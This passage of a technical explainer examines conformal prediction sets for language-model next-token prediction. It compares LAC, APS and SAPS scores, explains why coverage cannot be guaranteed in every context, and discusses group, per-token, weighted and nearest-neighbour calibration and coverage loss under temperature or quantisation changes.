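LAC has the smallest sets and the least even coverage. RAPS is a reasonable compromise, and on CIFAR-100 it has smaller sets and more even coverage than APS. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes the same trade-off for language models answering multiple-choice questions, where APS produces larger sets than LAC.

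*Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) points out that LAC's sets are provably the smallest only when the probabilities are correct. In experiments by Xi, Huang and colleagues, LAC's sets were smallest near temperature 1 and grew at lower temperatures.

A user can also discard the probabilities and score each token by its rank plus a random number between 0 and 1. If 90% of reference tokens are in the top 40, the sets have about 40 tokens in every context. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) notes that a purely rank-based score gives the same results from logits as from probabilities. Neither temperature nor overconfidence that leaves the ranking intact therefore affects it. But set size no longer reflects the model's uncertainty, and a context with one obvious continuation still gets about 39 unnecessary tokens.

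Kotla and Kotla compare their method only with versions of APS, so it is unclear how much of the reduction from 847 tokens on Gemma-2B a fixed top-$k$ list or LAC would have achieved.

*Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking* (2023) proposes a score between APS and pure ranks, called sorted adaptive prediction sets (SAPS). It keeps the probability of the top-ranked label, $\hat p_{\max}$, and replaces all the others with a constant step $\lambda$:

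$$s_{\text{SAPS}} = \begin{cases} U \cdot \hat p_{\max} & \text{if } r = 1 \\ \hat p_{\max} + (r - 2 + U)\,\lambda & \text{if } r \ge 2 \end{cases}$$

The set size then falls linearly as the top probability rises. With a step $\lambda$ of 0.01 and a threshold of 1.1, the set has about 16 tokens when the top token has a probability of 0.95, and about 101 when it has a probability of 0.10. The step strongly affects set size. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, Xi, Huang and colleagues found that sets averaged 27 classes with a step of 0.005 and 2.8 with a step of 0.1, compared with 9.1 for APS.

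SAPS is insensitive to noise in the tail because it ignores the probabilities of all tokens below the top one. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a context where two tokens each have half the probability from one where the top token has half and thousands of others share the rest. Both contexts get sets of the same size, although two tokens would be enough for the first.

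## Which contexts and tokens can be missed far more often than the stated rate?

Prediction sets with 90% average coverage can miss the reference token almost half the time in hard contexts, and they can miss some rare tokens every time. Suppose the sets contain the reference token 99% of the time in the easy 80% of positions, such as the end of a stock phrase, and 54% of the time in the hard 20%. Average coverage is then 90%, but the hard positions account for 92% of all misses.

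APS produces exactly these figures if the model's probabilities are correct in the easy contexts but too concentrated in the hard ones, where 46% of reference tokens come after the first 99% of the model's probability. With randomised scores, the threshold that covers 90% of all positions is 0.99. The easy contexts need only 0.90, so their sets are larger than necessary, while the sets in the hard contexts are too small.

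### How badly a group can do

The misses in a group of contexts are part of the total, which limits how high the group's miss rate can be. If the group makes up a share $w$ of all positions, its miss rate is at most $\alpha/w$. With 90% coverage, a group that makes up 20% of positions can have a miss rate of up to 50%. The guarantee puts no limit on the miss rate of a group that makes up 10% or less.

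*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, because higher accuracy for older patients would keep the average at 95%.

By the same arithmetic, a user can guarantee 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 5% of positions by aiming for 1 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 99.5% coverage overall. This remedy is crude, but Barber and colleagues prove that, for numerical predictions from continuous data, no method with this guarantee for every possible group can do essentially better. For next-token prediction, it requires a much higher threshold, which makes the sets much larger because covering the last few percent of probability already takes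 hundreds of tokens.

### Why no method can promise 90% in every context

It is impossible to guarantee conditional coverage for every source of text with useful sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates give a short proof for inputs that never repeat exactly, such as continuous measurements. A small change makes it work for text, where long contexts almost never repeat:

1. Pick any long context $x$ and any token, say "zebra". Let $p$ be the probability that a random position has exactly this context.
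2. Imagine a second source of text that is identical to the real one except that "zebra" always follows $x$.
3. A calibration set of $n$ examples contains $x$ with probability at most $np$. If it doesn't contain $x$, nothing in it distinguishes the two sources.
4. A method that promises 90% coverage in every context must include "zebra" after $x$ at least 90% of the time when the text comes from the second source. On text from the real source, it must therefore include "zebra" at least $0.9 - np$ of the time.

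If the context $x$ has a one in a billion chance of occurring and there are 3,000 calibration examples, $np$ is 0.000003. The same argument applies to every other token, so the average set after $x$ must contain almost 90% of the vocabulary, or about 230,000 tokens for Gemma-2B. A method that returned the whole vocabulary 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise would be just as good.

This holds for any source of text, however predictable. A method that guarantees coverage in every context can't give long sets only on strange text, because there is no way to establish from the calibration data that a context missing from it is ordinary. Coverage need not be uneven in practice. A perfect model would have 90% coverage in every context, but we couldn't prove this from any finite calibration set.

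The guarantee is possible when contexts repeat. If an application uses only twenty fixed prompts, the user can calibrate a separate threshold for each. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study the related problem of estimating the average outcome for each input, in cases between a few repeated inputs and continuous ones. They find that precise estimates are possible only if the effective number of different inputs is smaller than the square of the sample size, which is nine million for 3,000 examples.

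Extra assumptions also help. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that approximately guarantees coverage for individual inputs if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

### What a user can guarantee for groups of contexts

A user who chooses groups in advance, such as code, legal text and dialogue, can calibrate each one separately. The rank proof then applies within each group, so every group has at least 90% coverage. If groups overlap, the user can give each context the highest threshold among its groups. A French legal text would get the higher of the legal and French thresholds.

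In the example with easy and hard positions, separate calibration would lower the easy threshold from 0.99 to 0.90. If the hard reference tokens in the last 1% of probability have evenly spread scores, the hard threshold would rise to about 0.998. At Gemma-2B's average rate of 237 tokens per percentage point in the tail, this rise would add almost 200 tokens to the prediction set at each hard position.

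Smaller calibration sets also make coverage less predictable. Dividing 3,000 examples into ten equal groups raises the standard deviation of coverage from 0.55 to 1.7 percentage points.

A stronger guarantee would hold for every neighbourhood of similar contexts instead of a short list of groups. Barber and colleagues show that, for numerical predictions, this is possible without much longer intervals when the family of neighbourhoods has a VC dimension, a measure of complexity, well below $\delta n/\log^2 n$. Here $n$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the share of the data in the smallest neighbourhood. The VC dimension is $d+1$ for balls in a space of $d$ dimensions, so it is 2,001 if each context is a vector of 2,000 numbers. With 245,923 examples and neighbourhoods that each hold at least 5% of the data, the formula gives about 80, so the condition fails.

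### The sense in which APS is adaptive

APS adapts the size of each set to the model's probabilities, but its coverage is the same in every context only if those probabilities are right. With a perfect model, the randomised scores have the same distribution in every context, so one threshold gives the same coverage in all of them. Romano and colleagues argue informally that as a model's estimates approach the true probabilities and the calibration data grows, the sets approach those of the oracle, which have 90% coverage in each context.

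In their experiments, how uneven coverage was depended heavily on the model. They searched 1,000 random directions for the slab (a region between two parallel planes in the input space) with the worst coverage, considering only slabs that held at least 10% of the data. They chose the slab on one part of the test data and measured its coverage on the rest, because the worst of many slabs will look bad partly by chance.

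On images of handwritten digits, APS maintained 90% coverage in the worst slab when it used a neural network or a support vector classifier. With a random forest, coverage in the worst slab fell below 90%, although overall coverage was still 90%. In a simulation based on a decision tree, the random forest learned the probabilities well and had even coverage, while the support vector classifier did not.

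Despite their name, adaptive prediction sets (APS) therefore don't guarantee equal coverage across contexts. If the model is overconfident about dosages in medical text, for example, APS will give small sets there and miss the reference token more often than the stated rate.

### Sorting test results by what is known in advance

To check for uneven coverage, a researcher can group the test positions by any property of the context, such as its subject or the probability of the model's top candidate, and measure coverage in each group. A method with 90% coverage in every context would have 90% coverage in each group, apart from sampling noise. But a group can average 90% even if coverage is much lower in some of its contexts, so this check can miss uneven coverage.

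Sorting prediction sets by size is useful because users can see the size. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* divides sets for German–English translation into 75 size bins. Sets of up to 1,000 tokens achieved non-trivial coverage with a method that calibrates on similar contexts, but not with the baseline methods, so a small set from a baseline was not a sign of reliability.

Randomised sets complicate this check because their size depends partly on the random draw. In the earlier context with true probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, a threshold of 0.90 gives either one token or an empty set. When the sets are grouped by size, coverage is 97% for the one-token sets and 0% for the empty ones, although it is 90% for the context overall. The effect is small for sets of several hundred tokens.

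Kotla and Kotla sort their results by the probability the model gave to the reference token:

| Probability of the reference token | Test cases | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 847 | 91.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 624 | 89.4% | 4.8 |
| 0.1 or less | 529 | 88.1% | 7.2 |

They conclude that their method does not systematically fail for particular types of input. The table can't show this, because its rows are not types of input. The same context goes into different rows depending on the next token, which nobody knows when building the set.

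Even a perfect method can have low coverage in the bottom row of such a table. For example, if the model's probabilities are correct for the context "The capital of France is" with the eight-token vocabulary, a threshold of 0.90 always gives the set "Paris", "the", "a" and "located", which has exactly 90% coverage. "Paris", "the" and "a" have probabilities between 0.1 and 0.5, so coverage in the middle row is 100%. The other five tokens have a combined probability of 0.18, but the set includes only "located", which has probability 0.08, so coverage in the bottom row is 44%.

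Coverage can therefore differ between rows even when it is the same in every context. It can also differ between contexts when every row is at 90%, since a row could combine contexts with 100% coverage and contexts with 80%.

### Entropy groups in the OPT models

Ravfogel and colleagues made an early attempt to reduce uneven coverage in language models. They sorted their 245,923 Wikipedia positions into ten groups by entropy and calibrated a threshold for each group, using OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. The entropy of the model's distribution is

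$$H(x) = -\sum_{v \in V} \hat p(v \mid x) \ln \hat p(v \mid x)$$

It is 0.13 for the context with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, and 1.47 for "The capital of France is" in the eight-token example.

For a 90% target, the thresholds were above 0.9 in every group and highest where entropy was lowest. The researchers concluded that the models were always overconfident, especially when they seemed most certain. Larger models needed slightly higher thresholds, which the researchers describe as calibration getting worse with scale.

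The thresholds don't support these conclusions, because the researchers used the deterministic score, which gives the same pattern even for a perfect model. In the low-entropy example with true probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03, the deterministic threshold is 0.97. In the high-entropy example with twenty equally likely tokens, it is 0.90. The trend with scale may have a similar cause, since larger models are probably close to certain more often, and this alone would raise their deterministic scores.

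They also measured how often plain top-90% sets contained the actual next token in each group, which is better evidence. With a perfect model, a top-90% set has at least 90% coverage in every context, and 97% in the low-entropy example, so coverage below 90% in any group is a sign of overconfidence. Ulmer, Zerva and Martins measured coverage of 89.1% and 89.5% for two OPT models on web text, which suggests that the overconfidence was slight on average.

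Ravfogel and colleagues also report that the models were particularly overconfident when the next word was a function word, such as "the" or "of". They group positions by the reference token, so this result has the same weakness as Kotla and Kotla's table.

Finally, they generated text, choosing among the new thresholds at each step according to the entropy. The 350-million-parameter model continued 1,000 web prompts of 35 words for up to 200 tokens. On MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated text with that of human text, the new method scored 0.933 and ordinary top-p sampling 0.920. On BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference text, the scores were 0.840 and 0.843. Quality hardly changed, which isn't surprising, because raising $p$ from 0.90 to 0.97, for example, adds tokens that together have only a few percent of the probability, so the generator rarely draws them.

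Grouping predictions by entropy can even out coverage between confident and uncertain predictions, but each group still mixes many kinds of text. If a model were confident about both common phrases and chemical names, but right only about the phrases, both would fall in its low-entropy group.

### Why rare tokens do worse

Coverage for a particular token is the share of its occurrences in which the set contains it. This share can be very low even if coverage is 90% in every context. In the eight-token example, the set never contains "zebra", although the model gives it the correct probability. The same happens to any token that is always an unlikely candidate.

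Low coverage of rare tokens matters when those tokens are important, such as parts of drug names or unusual surnames. Research on this problem comes mostly from image classification, where a few classes are often very common and most are rare. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) used photographs of 1,081 plant species. With the LAC score and a 90% target, sets averaged only 1.57 species, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less.

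APS has the same bias in a milder form. In *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, Liu, Huang and Ong compared the frequent classes that make up half of the data with all the others. On a version of ImageNet with uneven class sizes, coverage of the two groups differed by 2.2 percentage points with APS and 7.5 with LAC. However, the APS sets were larger, averaging 36 classes compared with 15 for LAC.

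### A separate threshold for each token

The direct solution is to calibrate each token separately, using only the calibration examples in which it was the reference token. To build a set, the user compares each candidate token's score with its own threshold. This guarantees 90% coverage for every token, but each token needs at least 9 calibration examples. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates point out that a label with too few examples has an infinite threshold, so it enters every set.

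With 245,923 calibration positions, at most 27,324 different tokens can occur nine times or more. For Gemma-2B, that leaves at least 228,000 tokens with fewer than nine examples, and these would be in every prediction set. More data helps only slowly, because collecting nine examples of a token that occurs once in ten million positions takes about 90 million positions.

Separate thresholds failed in this way even with far fewer classes. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, the average set contained 780 of 1,081 plant species, 944 of 1,000 classes in the uneven version of ImageNet, and 7,430 of 8,142 species in a wildlife collection.

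### What grouping tokens buys, and what it costs

Setting a threshold for each group of tokens takes fewer examples than setting one for each token. A user could have one threshold for frequent tokens and another for rare ones, or separate thresholds for numbers, names and punctuation. Statisticians call the general method Mondrian conformal prediction. It guarantees coverage for each group as a whole, and the groups can depend on the context, the token or both.

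Liu, Huang and Ong tested APS with a 90% coverage target on two groups, frequent and rare classes. In the table, imbalance is the number of examples in the most common class divided by the number in the least common, and the gap is the difference in coverage between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Dataset and imbalance | Gap, one threshold | Gap, two thresholds | Average size, one threshold | Average size, two thresholds |
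|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 36.4 | 38.1 |
| ImageNet, 8.3 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 35.3 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 50 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

The second threshold made the sets 2% to 9% larger and closed much of the gap in three of the four cases. The remaining gap is probably mostly sampling noise, since both groups have a coverage guarantee and the researchers averaged the absolute size of the gap. For LAC, the sets grew by up to 20%.

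The researchers' own method keeps a single threshold but adds a penalty to low-ranked candidates from frequent classes. On the first ImageNet dataset, this reduced the APS gap to 1.1 points and the average set to 34.0 classes. With LAC, it also narrowed the gap, but the average set grew from 15.4 to 17.9 classes.

Two groups can have equal coverage even when coverage varies widely between the classes within them, and this variation is hard to measure. On the first ImageNet dataset, standard APS's coverage of each class differed from the target by 19 points on average. But the dataset had only 2,453 test images for 1,000 classes. With one image per class, measured coverage is either 0 or 100%, so even a method with exactly 90% coverage for every class would appear to miss the target by 18 points on average. With two images per class, the average would be 16 points. Most of the 19 points could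 therefore be noise, and tests of rare tokens would have the same problem.

Ding and colleagues offer two compromises between using a single threshold for all classes and a separate one for each class. The first divides the model's probability for a class by how common the class is overall, and includes classes with a high ratio. They prove that with the true probabilities, this method gives the highest coverage, averaged equally across classes, for a given set size. On the plant photographs, it reduced the number of species with coverage of 50% or less from 421 to 180, while the average set grew from 1.57 to 2.57 species. The usual 90% guarantee still holds. Many species had few test images, but the researchers obtained similar overall results on a smaller dataset with 100 test images per class.

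The second compromise takes a weighted average of the common threshold and each class's own threshold. With 99% of the weight on the class's own threshold, the average set shrank from 780 plant species to 7.6, and from 7,430 wildlife species to 55.8. Guaranteed coverage drops to 80%, because the new set can miss the true class only if at least one of the two original sets does, and each does so up to 10% of the time. Actual coverage was close to 90%.

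Both methods are riskier with a language model's vocabulary. Suppose "the" makes up 4% of all tokens and "zebra" one in a million. If the model gives "the" a probability of 0.20 and "zebra" 0.005 after "The capital of France is", the ratio of probability to frequency is 0.20/0.04 = 5 for "the" and 0.005/0.000001 = 5,000 for "zebra", so "zebra" would enter the set long before "the". For a token this rare, a small error in its estimated probability or frequency changes the ratio enormously. Higher thresholds for rare tokens cause a similar problem, since a group of 200,000 rare tokens can add thousands of candidates to every set, even when the next word is obvious.

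## Does the guarantee survive running text, new domains and changed inference settings?

The coverage guarantee holds almost unchanged in running text if the calibration positions come from many separate documents. It doesn't carry over to a new kind of text or to new model settings. In one set of experiments, changing the settings after calibration reduced average coverage from 90% to 64%. Recalibrating is the surest remedy in either case.

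### Neighbouring tokens

Neighbouring positions in a text share a subject, an author and most of their context. A model that does badly on one sentence of a chemistry paper will probably do badly on the next, so the scores within a document tend to be high together or low together.

Suppose half of all documents are easy, with reference-token scores spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other half are hard, with scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If a user calibrates on 3,000 positions from a single document, the threshold is about 0.45 if that document is easy and about 0.95 if it is hard.

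| Calibration document | Coverage on a new easy document | Coverage on a new hard document |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0% |
| Hard | 100% | 90% |

Average coverage is 70%, and taking more positions from the same document wouldn't raise it.

The simplest solution is to pick one random position from each of many documents. If the documents are exchangeable, so are the chosen positions, and the rank proof applies to a random position in a new document. This coverage is an average over documents, so a 10-token message counts as much as a 10,000-token report. A user who wants an average over tokens can instead pick random tokens from a collection so large that two picks rarely come from the same document.

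### Many positions from each document

Using one position per document wastes most of the text. If $K$ documents supply $m$ positions each and the user computes the threshold in the usual way, average coverage at a random position in a new document is still at least

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{K}{K+1}.$$

This follows from applying the rank argument to whole documents:

1. At the usual threshold, the calibration documents have an average coverage of at least $1-\alpha$. Even if the new document has no coverage at all, the average over all $K+1$ documents is at least $(1-\alpha)K/(K+1)$.
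2. Let $q^*$ be the smallest threshold at which the average over all $K+1$ documents reaches that value. It doesn't depend on which document is the new one, so the new document's expected coverage at $q^*$ is the same as any other's, and therefore at least $(1-\alpha)K/(K+1)$.
3. The usual threshold is at least as high as $q^*$, so it covers at least as much.

For a 90% target, the guaranteed coverage is 45% with one document, 89.1% with 100 and 89.9% with 1,000. To guarantee 90% using $m$ positions from each of $K$ documents, the user can set the threshold to the $\lceil m(K+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. With 100 positions from each of 100 documents, this is the 9,090th of 10,000 scores instead of the 9,001st. The threshold is finite only if there are at least nine documents, however long they are.

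Statisticians call data with this structure hierarchical. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) mentions work by Dunn and others on conformal methods that pool information across such groups.

Dependence has a larger effect on how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another. Let $r$ be the correlation between misses at two positions in the same document. The $Km$ scores are then worth about as much as

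$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Km}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. With $r = 0.05$, a value chosen for illustration, 10,000 scores from 100 documents are worth about 1,700. The standard deviation of coverage is 0.73 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for 10,000 independent scores. More positions from the same 100 documents could never be worth more than $K/r = 2{,}000$ independent scores. Taking ten positions from each of 1,000 documents is much better, because those 10,000 scores are worth about 6,900.

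Misses also cluster within the documents where people use the sets. With the same correlation, the coverage measured on 100 positions of one new document has a standard deviation of about 7 points, compared with 3 points if the positions were independent. The sets could easily miss a fifth of the tokens in a single document.

### Dependent tokens can have independent scores

If the model's probabilities are correct given all the preceding text, each randomised score is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever came before it, so the scores are independent even at neighbouring positions. The guarantee would then hold exactly, even with calibration on a single document. But real models make errors that persist through a document, which makes the scores dependent.

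Deterministic scores lack this property, so a document full of stock phrases has different scores from a poem even if the model is perfect.

Another argument for calibrating on running text relies on mixing, which means that the current text helps less and less in predicting text further ahead. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Ravfogel and colleagues used this argument to defend their use of standard conformal prediction. They argued that text behaves like a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its current state, and cited a result by Oliveira and others that coverage drops only negligibly for such processes. Ulmer and colleagues point out that Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this claim.

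The argument is plausible for a long stream of many documents, where the subject changes regularly. It is weak for a single document, because the author, language and subject may stay the same throughout. In the example with easy and hard documents, the difficulty never changes within a document, so distance between positions doesn't help.

### When the text changes

A threshold calibrated on news articles can be too low for medical notes. The proof of the guarantee requires the new score to be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores, which is no longer true in that case.

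Barber and colleagues deal with this by giving each calibration example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, with higher weights for examples that should resemble the new one. The weights are normalised as

$$\tilde w_i = \frac{w_i}{1 + w_1 + \dots + w_n},$$

where the 1 in the denominator is for the new example. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which the calibration scores at or below $q$ have a total normalised weight of at least $1-\alpha$. With all weights equal to 1, this gives the usual threshold.

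For example, suppose that 9 of 19 calibration scores are recent and have a weight of 1, and the other 10 are old and have a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 14, or 15 with the new example, so a 90% target requires the scores at or below the threshold to have a total weight of at least 13.5. If the largest score is old, the threshold can be the second largest score, because the remaining weights add up to exactly 13.5. If the largest score is recent, the remaining weights add up to only 13, so the threshold must be the largest score.

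The resulting guarantee includes a term for the loss of coverage:

$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\text{TV}}\big(S, S^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $S$ is the list of all $n+1$ scores, and $S^{(i)}$ is the same list after calibration example $i$ and the new example swap places. The total variation distance $d_{\text{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is 0 and the weights do not reduce coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the result for general prediction sets, using distances between the examples themselves, which are at least as large as those between their scores.

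When the examples are independent, the loss is at most $2\sum_i \tilde w_i d_i$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of example $i$ and the new example. Suppose a user wants sets for medical text, has 900 news examples and 100 medical ones, and knows that the distance between the two sources is 0.1.

| Weight of each news example | Limit on the loss of coverage (points) | Effective number of examples |
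|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 330 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

The true loss of coverage is usually well below the limit, and with plenty of independent data it can't be much more than half the limit. Coverage can also rise if the new text is easier for the model than the calibration text.

A user rarely knows the distance, and estimating it requires examples from the new domain. A user with a hundred such examples can calibrate on them directly. The method is more useful when text changes gradually, because the user then needs to know only that recent examples are more relevant than old ones.

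For gradual change, Barber and colleagues suggest weights of $\rho^{\,n+1-i}$ for some $\rho$ below 1, so that each example counts slightly more than the one before. If the distance to the new example grows by at most $\varepsilon$ per step into the past, the loss of coverage is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\rho)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$ and $\rho = 0.999$, the bound is 2 percentage points. If the data changed abruptly $k$ examples ago, the loss of coverage is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho = 0.99$, the bound is below 5 percentage points after 300 examples.

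They tested these weights on predictions of how much electricity two Australian states exchanged. Ordinary conformal prediction with a 90% target covered only 85.2% of 3,444 observations, while weights with $\rho = 0.99$ raised coverage to 89.0%. When they shuffled the same data, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the order of the data had caused the shortfall. Coverage can fall short on text for the same reason, and a test that shuffles old and new documents together before splitting them would not reveal it.

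Barber and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one for covariate shift, in which the mix of contexts changes but the distribution of the next token in each context stays the same. The earlier method weights each example by its context's frequency in the new text divided by its frequency in the calibration text. If the calibration text is 90% news and 10% medical notes, and the new text is half news and half notes, the weights are 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for news and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for notes. Weighting restores the guarantee without a loss term, but the user has to know these ratios or estimate them well. Separate thresholds for news and medical notes are safer because they work for any mix.

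### Adjusting the threshold while reading

In some applications, the reference token appears soon after the prediction. A program that suggests the next word, for example, sees what its user types. Barber and colleagues describe a method by Gibbs and Candès that uses such feedback, asking for more coverage after too many misses and less after too few. The same idea works on the threshold directly:

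$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set at position $t$ missed the reference token and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a 90% target, each miss raises the threshold by 0.009 and each hit lowers it by 0.001.

This rule needs no assumption about the text. The set contains the whole vocabulary and can't miss when the threshold is 1 or more, and it is empty and always misses when the threshold is below 0. The threshold therefore stays within a range of length $1+\gamma$, and the share of misses over $T$ positions differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(1+\gamma)/(\gamma T)$. With $\gamma = 0.01$, this bound is about 1 percentage point after 10,000 positions.

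Only the long-run average is guaranteed, so the sets could contain the whole vocabulary for one stretch of text and be far too small for the next. Steps of 0.009 are also coarse for a language model, because a set can gain hundreds of tokens when the threshold rises from 0.98 to 0.989.

### Calibrating on the nearest neighbours

Ulmer and colleagues applied the weighted method to language models by choosing new calibration examples for every prediction. Their algorithm first runs the model on held-out text and stores two things for each position: the reference token's APS score and the model's hidden vector, a list of numbers by which the network represents the context. For a new context, it then does the following:

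1. It finds the 100 stored vectors nearest to the new context's vector.
2. It gives each neighbour a weight of $\exp(-d^2/\tau)$, where $d$ is the distance between the two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how quickly the weights fall.
3. It computes the weighted threshold from the neighbours' scores.
4. It builds the APS set with that threshold and includes the token that crosses it.

The method was tested on the M2M100 translation models and on OPT. For OPT, the stored examples came from 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and the test text came from the web, so the kind of text changed too. The table compares the method with plain top-90% sets and gives set size as an average share of the vocabulary.

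| Model and task | Coverage, top 90% | Set size, top 90% | Coverage, neighbours | Set size, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100 400M, German–English | 92.1% | 48% | 83.3% | 17% |
| M2M100 400M, Japanese–English | 92.6% | 54% | 84.7% | 18% |
| M2M100 1.2B, German–English | 83.4% | 38% | 88.7% | 25% |
| M2M100 1.2B, Japanese–English | 79.6% | 42% | 89.0% | 30% |
| OPT 350M, web text | 89.1% | 5% | 94.2% | 17% |
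| OPT 1.3B, web text | 89.5% | 5% | 95.4% | 20% |

The larger translation model shows a clear gain, with higher coverage from smaller sets. In the other rows, one method has higher coverage and the other has smaller sets, so it isn't clear which is better. The coverage comparison also omits the most obvious baseline, standard APS with a single calibrated threshold. The only calibrated baseline is the entropy-group method, whose sets contained most of the vocabulary.

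All of these sets are too large for a person to read. OPT has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 17% of it is about 8,500 candidates. The formula for the weighted threshold suggests one cause. For a 90% target, if the neighbours' weights add up to less than 9, the threshold is infinite and the set is the whole vocabulary. This happens when the nearest stored contexts are far away, because their weights are small. With only 10 neighbours, the weights must average at least 0.9 to avoid it. In a test with 10 neighbours on German–English translation, coverage rose to 99.2% and the sets grew to 39% of the vocabulary.

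### How far the nearest-neighbour guarantee reaches

In translation, coverage was up to 8 points below the 90% target. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't raise it further by changing $\tau$ without making the sets extremely large.

In their additional experiments with the smaller M2M100 model, coverage for Japanese–English fell further below the 90% target, to 74.5% from 84.7% in the main results. Coverage for German–English was above the target, at 94.4% compared with 83.3%. A different value of $\tau$ might explain these differences. They chose $\tau$ by random search and found that the best value was sometimes "hidden" in a narrow range.

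With a target of 50%, coverage also varied, from 27% of tokens for Japanese–English to 61% for German–English and 72% for OPT. Including the crossing token explains some of the excess for German–English and OPT, because every set then contains at least the model's first choice, but it can't explain the shortfall for Japanese–English.

The bound of Barber and colleagues doesn't rule out such errors, because it assumes fixed weights, and here the weights depend on the new context and the stored ones. Barber and colleagues say their result still applies if each distance is conditional on the weights, but nobody can compute those distances for a language model. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge the departure from the original proof and argue from their experiments that the bound remains useful. But the experiments show only how often the sets contained the reference token on these texts, so users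 would have to measure coverage again on their own texts.

They also simulated a changed distribution by adding random noise to the hidden vectors of the translation model and to the input vectors of OPT. In the OPT test, plain top-90% sets stayed about the same size and lost coverage. The sets based on entropy groups grew to include the whole vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour sets grew as the noise increased, and their coverage stayed close to the target. This is as expected from the formula, because noise moves a vector away from its neighbours, which lowers their weights and raises the threshold.

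Random noise is a limited stand-in for a new domain. A medical note might have a hidden vector close to those of ordinary sentences even though the model is much worse at predicting its next token. The neighbours' scores would then be too low, and the distances would give no warning.

The size of the nearest-neighbour sets is also a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. For German–English translation, the correlation between set size and entropy was −0.14 without noise and −0.45 with the most noise, so sets tended to be smaller when the model's probability was more spread out. For plain top-90% sets, the correlation was between 0.81 and 0.87. Ulmer and colleagues interpret the difference as flexibility, because their sets use evidence from similar contexts. But a user who assumes that a short list means the model is confident would often be wrong.

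### When the model's settings change

Changing the inference settings can lower coverage even if the text stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser calibrated models under one combination of settings and used them under another. They used twelve combinations of temperature (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2) and weight precision (16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit). Storing weights with fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory.

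The experiments covered eight models with 1.5 to about 7 billion parameters and four tasks: two multiple-choice question sets, one text classification task and one task that involved choosing actions on a phone. The prediction sets contained answer labels instead of vocabulary tokens. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each possible answer, then converted these averages into probabilities over the answers.

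The table shows the average coverage of the eight models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% target. "Same" means calibration under these settings, "other" is the average over calibration under the eleven other combinations of settings, and "worst" uses the least favourable combination for each model.

| Task | LAC, same | LAC, other | LAC, worst | APS, same | APS, other | APS, worst |
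|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 97.1% | 72.8% | 58.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 98.3% | 88.8% | 82.2% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 93.0% |

APS lost about as much coverage as LAC on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with up to ten options. Its coverage stayed higher only because it started at 97% instead of 90%. By the rank proof, APS should also cover about 90% when the settings match, unless many scores tie. The paper doesn't explain the excess. The program may have used a more generous rule to build its sets than in calibration, for example by including the crossing label.

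The high starting point also made the sets nearly useless. With matching settings, the average APS set on MMLU-Pro contained 8.4 of the ten or so options.

### Why a lower temperature reduces APS coverage

Lowering the temperature raises APS scores. In the three-token example with logits 3, 2 and 0, the deterministic scores of tokens a and b are 0.547 and 0.878 at a temperature of 2, so a threshold of 0.90 accepts both. At a temperature of 0.4, the score of a is 0.924, so the same threshold gives an empty set.

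For next-token APS, a threshold calibrated at a higher temperature than the one used at inference is therefore too low, and the sets miss the true token too often. Calibrating at a lower temperature makes the threshold too high, which keeps coverage at or above the target but makes the sets larger than necessary.

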